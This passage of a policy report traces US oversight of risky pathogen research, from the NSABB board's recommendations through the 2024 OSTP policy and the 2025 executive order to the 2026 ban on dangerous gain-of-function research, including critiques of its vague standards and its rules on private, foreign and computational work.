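The board recommended that ePPP research at foreign institutions with US support go through a review equivalent to the one for domestic research. This included indirect support through subawards and contracts, which is how the Wuhan Institute of Virology received NIH money. US officials would also have examined the foreign laboratory's safety and security measures. Epstein points out that the 2017 policy already didn't distinguish between domestic and foreign recipients. He suspects that the board stated this explicitly because of the controversy over research in China.

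Kari Debbink, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, warned the board that forcing Americans to cut ties with foreign researchers who do not work under US standards would weaken the response to global outbreaks. The recommendation was narrower than that. It would have applied to US-funded ePPP research, not to scientific contact in general, and would have required equivalent rules, not identical ones. The board also called for renewed efforts to raise international standards. Some foreign laboratories would presumably still have failed the test and lost US support for this work, which was the rule's purpose if their safeguards were inadequate.

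### Research without federal money

The board's statements about private research did not quite match. The summary of the draft called for equivalent oversight of all relevant research in the United States, whatever its source of funding, but the detailed version covered only research at institutions that receive federal support. London, who suggested merging the recommendations on domestic and foreign research, used the broader wording.

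The narrower version would have taken an arrangement already used in the DURC policies and extended it to ePPP research. In its October 2023 comments, the Center for Health Security pointed to a similar model in NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA. An organization that receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such projects, including those a company pays for. The center thought the government could extend ePPP oversight this way without issuing new regulations.

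A company that takes no federal money would remain outside such a system. Epstein's 2023 National Defense University article, *Private sector research could pose a pandemic risk*, gives the example of Canadian academics who announced in 2018 that they had synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with pharmaceutical industry funding. They were trying to develop a vaccine, and the product was not supposed to spread or cause disease. But the project showed that money and skill for this kind of work exist outside government. The Congressional Research Service says it is difficult to know how much private ePPP research there is in the United States, and Epstein told Undark for its 2024 article *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* that he was not sure any was happening.

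Eyal's group thought the possibility justified "legally binding, exceptionless regulation" of all ePPP research and DURC that the United States funds or hosts. Even if 90 percent of such studies went through review, they argued, an accident in one of the others could be catastrophic. They also suggested a temporary moratorium until the law was in place. Some virologists agreed about the scope of the rules. Randy Albrecht of Mount Sinai, who worried about other parts of the draft, said a single clear regulation covering research, whoever funds it, would be good.

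The White House could not have issued such a rule on its own. An agency can refuse to fund an experiment, or attach conditions to a grant that cover the recipient's other work, but it cannot forbid a company to run that experiment with its own money unless Congress has authorized the agency to do so. The board recommended the goal without choosing a legal means of achieving it, and Epstein describes two.

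The select agent rules are binding federal regulations on the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Congress required them in 2002, and HHS and the Department of Agriculture run them. Laboratories must register, staff must pass federal background checks, and some experiments need advance federal approval. The rules apply to companies as well as universities. Epstein suggests that HHS might add enhanced pandemic pathogens to the list and make creating or using them a "restricted experiment", which is illegal without approval. This would need no new law, and the departments could revise the definition as the science changed.

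Entries on the list name an organism or describe a particular construct, such as deliberately made hybrids of the two SARS coronaviruses, whereas the board defined an ePPP by what it would probably do, using words such as "moderately" and "likely". Epstein warns that a court might find such a definition too vague for binding law, because constitutional due process requires that people be able to tell what is prohibited. An official applying a funding policy can settle a doubtful case by asking more questions, but a researcher who faces penalties under a regulation needs to know beforehand whether the rule applies.

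Congress could pass a new statute that described the research it wanted to control and gave an agency the power to write detailed regulations. The statute could also create a new regulator that does not fund research. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes an independent agency that would run the select agent program and oversee research regardless of who paid for it. A statute would give the government clearer authority than a stretched reading of the 2002 law. It would also be harder to correct, since only Congress can amend it, so Epstein would leave anything likely to change to the regulations.

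A new statute would not remove the vagueness problem, because due process limits Congress too. Lawmakers could reduce the vagueness by describing specific organisms and experiments, but that would bring back the main weakness of the lists the board wanted to abandon. It might be better to let laboratories ask for a binding ruling before they start work, which either route could provide.

According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of wider regulation also argue that it could raise costs, discourage innovation and push research to countries with looser rules. Congress has traditionally been reluctant to regulate scientific research by statute. It could have covered privately funded research in the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022, but it limited OSTP's new mandate to federally funded research.

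## What did the government adopt, and what replaced it?

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) adopted much of what the board had recommended. A year later, President Trump ordered a replacement. The resulting policy, issued in July 2026, bans federal funding for some research that the board had only wanted institutions and officials to review.

### New powers and narrower options

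Until 2022, OSTP could only recommend that departments review research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein explains that the PREVENT Pandemics Act let it issue a policy that binds federal funders and the people they fund. The act was also the first federal statute to mention this research. Congress did not define the pathogens it meant, but it told OSTP to make the policy's scope clear, release more information where security allowed, and identify projects that became dangerous only after they had started.

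Congress passed the Act a month before the board's vote, so it was not a response to the report. Parker described the recommendations to a House subcommittee in October 2023, but Congress did not extend oversight to private research.

In September 2023, OSTP asked for public comments on the board's ideas and on some milder versions, such as limiting DURC review to select agents and other high-risk pathogens. According to the Federal Register notice, OSTP was also considering a narrower exemption for vaccine work, which would have covered only research directly tied to testing or producing vaccines, rather than all activities "associated with" developing and producing them, as the 2017 exemption did.

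The notice's draft definition of "reasonably anticipated" covered any outcome that "an individual" with relevant expertise would expect with a non-trivial likelihood. In the final version, OSTP changed this to outcomes that such experts would "generally" expect, so one unusually worried scientist would not be enough to trigger a review.

### What OSTP adopted in 2024

OSTP released its policy on May 6, 2024, and gave agencies and institutions a year to prepare. Category 1 covered dual use research of concern (DURC), and Category 2 covered research on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" (PEPPs), the new name for ePPPs. The new word order made it clearer that the starting organism did not have to be a pandemic threat already.

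| The board's recommendation | The 2024 policy |
|---|---|
| Merge the two oversight systems | Adopted |
| Include "moderately" transmissible and virulent pathogens | Largely adopted: wide and uncontrollable spread, and "moderate to severe" disease |
| Add a "severe threat" test | Adopted with a lower bar, a "significant" threat |
| End the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work | Adopted |
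| Check work with any pathogen for the seven effects | Partly adopted: a wider scope than before, but not every pathogen |
| Reword two criteria for department-level review | Mostly rejected |
| Cover relevant research whatever its source of funding | Not adopted |

The policy settled the "and/or" question by requiring that a potential pandemic pathogen be capable of both spreading widely and causing at least moderate disease. A very contagious virus that killed one in 500 people would therefore qualify, but one that barely spread between people would not, however deadly an experiment made it. That experiment might still count as DURC.

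OSTP also reassured surveillance and vaccine researchers somewhat, though it didn't restore their exemption. It wrote that their work was "typically" outside Category 2 but told them to watch for unexpected results that might bring it into that category. In an emergency, an agency head could suspend oversight of urgent research for 180 days and then renew the suspension. Epstein would have allowed only one suspension, since 180 days is long enough to finish a review.

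He thinks Category 2 probably covered more research than the 2017 policy without adding much harmless research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) similarly described the new rules as broader than the old ones but narrower than the 2023 proposal.

### The missing rule

Epstein mainly objects to a deletion that the board had not requested. The deleted requirement, from the 2017 policy, let officials approve a project only if the pathogen it would create was a "credible source" of a future human pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle because it stopped researchers from building pathogens they had dreamed up out of the blue. If a pathogen is very unlikely to arise outside the laboratory, studying it offers little protection, and the laboratory becomes the most likely source of an outbreak.

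OSTP kept the requirement that benefits justify risks, so reviewers could still have rejected such a project. But Epstein worries that researchers could now argue that the basic knowledge they gained might someday help stop a pandemic. That argument could justify any risk, because nobody can put an upper limit on the value of a future discovery. He found the deletion hard to explain and warned that observers might suspect an agency of wanting to fund experiments that the rule would have blocked. Keeping the rule would have blocked few worthwhile projects, since a project that failed it would rarely have benefits large enough to justify the risk of a pandemic.

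Epstein also found two smaller gaps. The policy covered modifying pathogens and reviving extinct ones, but not turning a harmless microbe into a pathogen or designing an entirely new one. He thought that neither kind of work was likely to be possible soon and that changing a few words would close both gaps.

Supporters of tighter rules mostly had a favorable early reaction. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and longtime critic of federal policy, gave the new policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects. A *New York Times* opinion piece, summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called the policy the clearest set of rules in the world for this research. Its writers still wanted Congress to apply it to all PEPP research,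 regardless of who funded it.

### The 2025 order and the pause

In January 2025, NIH announced that it would apply the policy from May 6 (NIH, 2025). On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. Officials took more than 14 months to write it. The order also brought back the term "gain-of-function", which OSTP had deliberately avoided in its rules since 2017.

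In June 2025, NIH ended support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it everywhere else. *Science* later reported that NIH had paused 40 projects, in a story that the Chinese site Huxiu republished in translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, without using pathogens directly.

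There is a case for reviewing some tuberculosis experiments, since a drug-resistant strain could do serious harm. It is harder to see how an antibody study could release anything dangerous. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts had warned when the order appeared that its wording was vague and could block useful, fairly safe research. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

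### What the 2026 policy bans

OSTP approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, 2026, and the administration released it on July 28. It replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies.

Federal agencies may no longer fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which the policy defines by two conditions:

- The research seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent.
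- It "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system or serious losses in agricultural trade.

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven experimental effects in the DURC policies. The board had also wanted to apply these effects to every pathogen, but only to decide which projects needed review. Under the 2026 policy, a laboratory cannot get federal money to make a common hospital bacterium resistant to an antibiotic if the new strain could have significant consequences for society.

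The ban includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. Their creation was one of the possibilities behind Epstein's second gap. Some scientists fear that immune systems could not fight them, though *Science* reported that others think a ban is premature.

Research that "could potentially" have one of the seven outcomes and cause significant harm is classed separately as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies can fund it if a new federal body reviews it and finds that it does not meet the definition of the banned kind. Officials defined "the potential" for an outcome by reusing OSTP's 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated", which requires a non-trivial likelihood. But they did not define "substantial risk", so an experiment could be eligible for review or banned outright depending on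 how someone reads that phrase.

A footnote qualifies the ban by stating that some research will help develop medical countermeasures and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. Taken literally, this could let reviewers approve a vaccine project that would otherwise meet the definition. That may be sensible, but researchers cannot know how large the benefit must be.

### Who decides, and what happens to violators

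Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal involves either class of research. If it might, they and a university committee of at least five experts must analyze its risks and benefits. A designated university official must certify that each application is accurate. Before an agency can fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher and committee must write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become the banned kind.

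These documents go to a new federal body, which the government calls an "independent third-party review body". It should normally answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had asked for such time limits. The new body must name its members and report each year on its recommendations. It may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that the policy did not apply to their work. These audits could address a weakness in the NSABB's plan by catching projects that investigators wrongly cleared.

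According to *Science*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer grade their own work. That is a reasonable criticism of the old system, but the new body is less independent than the term "third-party" suggests. The funding agencies set it up, and its members include officials as well as outside experts. Formally, it can only make a recommendation to the agency, whereas HHS could block a project under the 2017 policy.

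The new body will also write its own review criteria. The government did not restore the "credible source" rule to the policy, so this body will decide whether to revive it.

Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Agencies may also treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the institution. Funding agreements must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A false certification could therefore lead to a fraud case as well as the loss of a grant.

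If an experiment unexpectedly produces a result that may meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Failing to "recognize and report" such research can bring the same funding penalties. This is severe because the definition is so uncertain that a scientist could honestly fail to recognize the problem.

### Private and foreign research

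An institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its research, including projects with other funders. Each year it must tell its main federal funder about any privately funded research in the banned or potential class. The policy "strongly encourages" these institutions to make plans for stopping banned research, but does not clearly require them to stop it when it is privately funded. Still, the reports should give officials a better idea of how much of this research exists.

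The government encourages companies without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. The White House acknowledged in a footnote that Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research. It asked a working group to explore new laws and regulations.

NIH is separately trying to widen its laboratory safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA with a policy on all kinds of biohazards. The policy would cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and the draft was still under consideration in mid-November.

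The rules on foreign research go well beyond the equivalent oversight that the NSABB wanted. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for all life-science research in countries of concern, and for research elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. As written, the ban covers even a cancer study that uses no pathogen. *Science* named China as one of the affected countries. In other countries, agencies must check that the institution meets US safety and security standards, which is closer to what the board wanted.

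### Computational research

Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the NSABB had discussed software that might find ways to make a pathogen spread faster. The board eventually advised against adding computational work to DURC review for now, but wanted the government to keep assessing the risks. In its 2023 request for comments, OSTP raised the possibility of covering models that directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and datasets good enough to build such models. After OSTP issued the 2024 policy, the *New York Times* opinion piece said that the government still needed rules for AI and other computational tools.

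The 2026 policy allows federal funding for purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves an entity of concern. The restrictions begin when researchers propose to make the designed agent in a laboratory. This is a sensible boundary for preventing accidents, since a computer model cannot infect anyone. It does less to prevent misuse, because someone else could try to build a published design.

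OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration had warned in July 2025 that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. The government had also assigned the NSABB to study biological AI models, but the 2026 policy cites no findings from that work and gives the board no role in the monitoring or the new reviews.

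### A clear standard?

ASPR, the government's preparedness agency, defends the policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It says the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard" and is not meant to impede basic or applied research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the release, Bhattacharya praised the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

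Even some scientists who favor tighter rules say the standard is unclear. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, told *Science* that the policy could be implemented in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who had thought the NSABB's proposal too broad, said the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Both quotations appear in the Society of Environmental Journalists' excerpt, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

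The policy is likely to deter scientists from permitted research, whatever the motive behind it. A scientist who cannot tell whether an experiment is banned, and whose university could lose its funding over a mistake, has good reason to study something else. Gronvall's charge about motives is hard to prove, and the policy contains some protection for medical research.

The American Society for Microbiology, which had supported the NSABB's work in 2023, also objected. It warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to US standards but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training at home instead of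 banning research.

Under the policy, the 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their instructions and the new review system exists. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page likewise says that paused projects must wait for the agency's own requirements, so even researchers whose work turns out to be permissible cannot yet resume it. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' instructions. Its implementation section allows 120 days, until November 17, 2026, and its introduction allows 180, until January 16, 2027. On November 16, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, was still advising institutions to watch for agency guidance.
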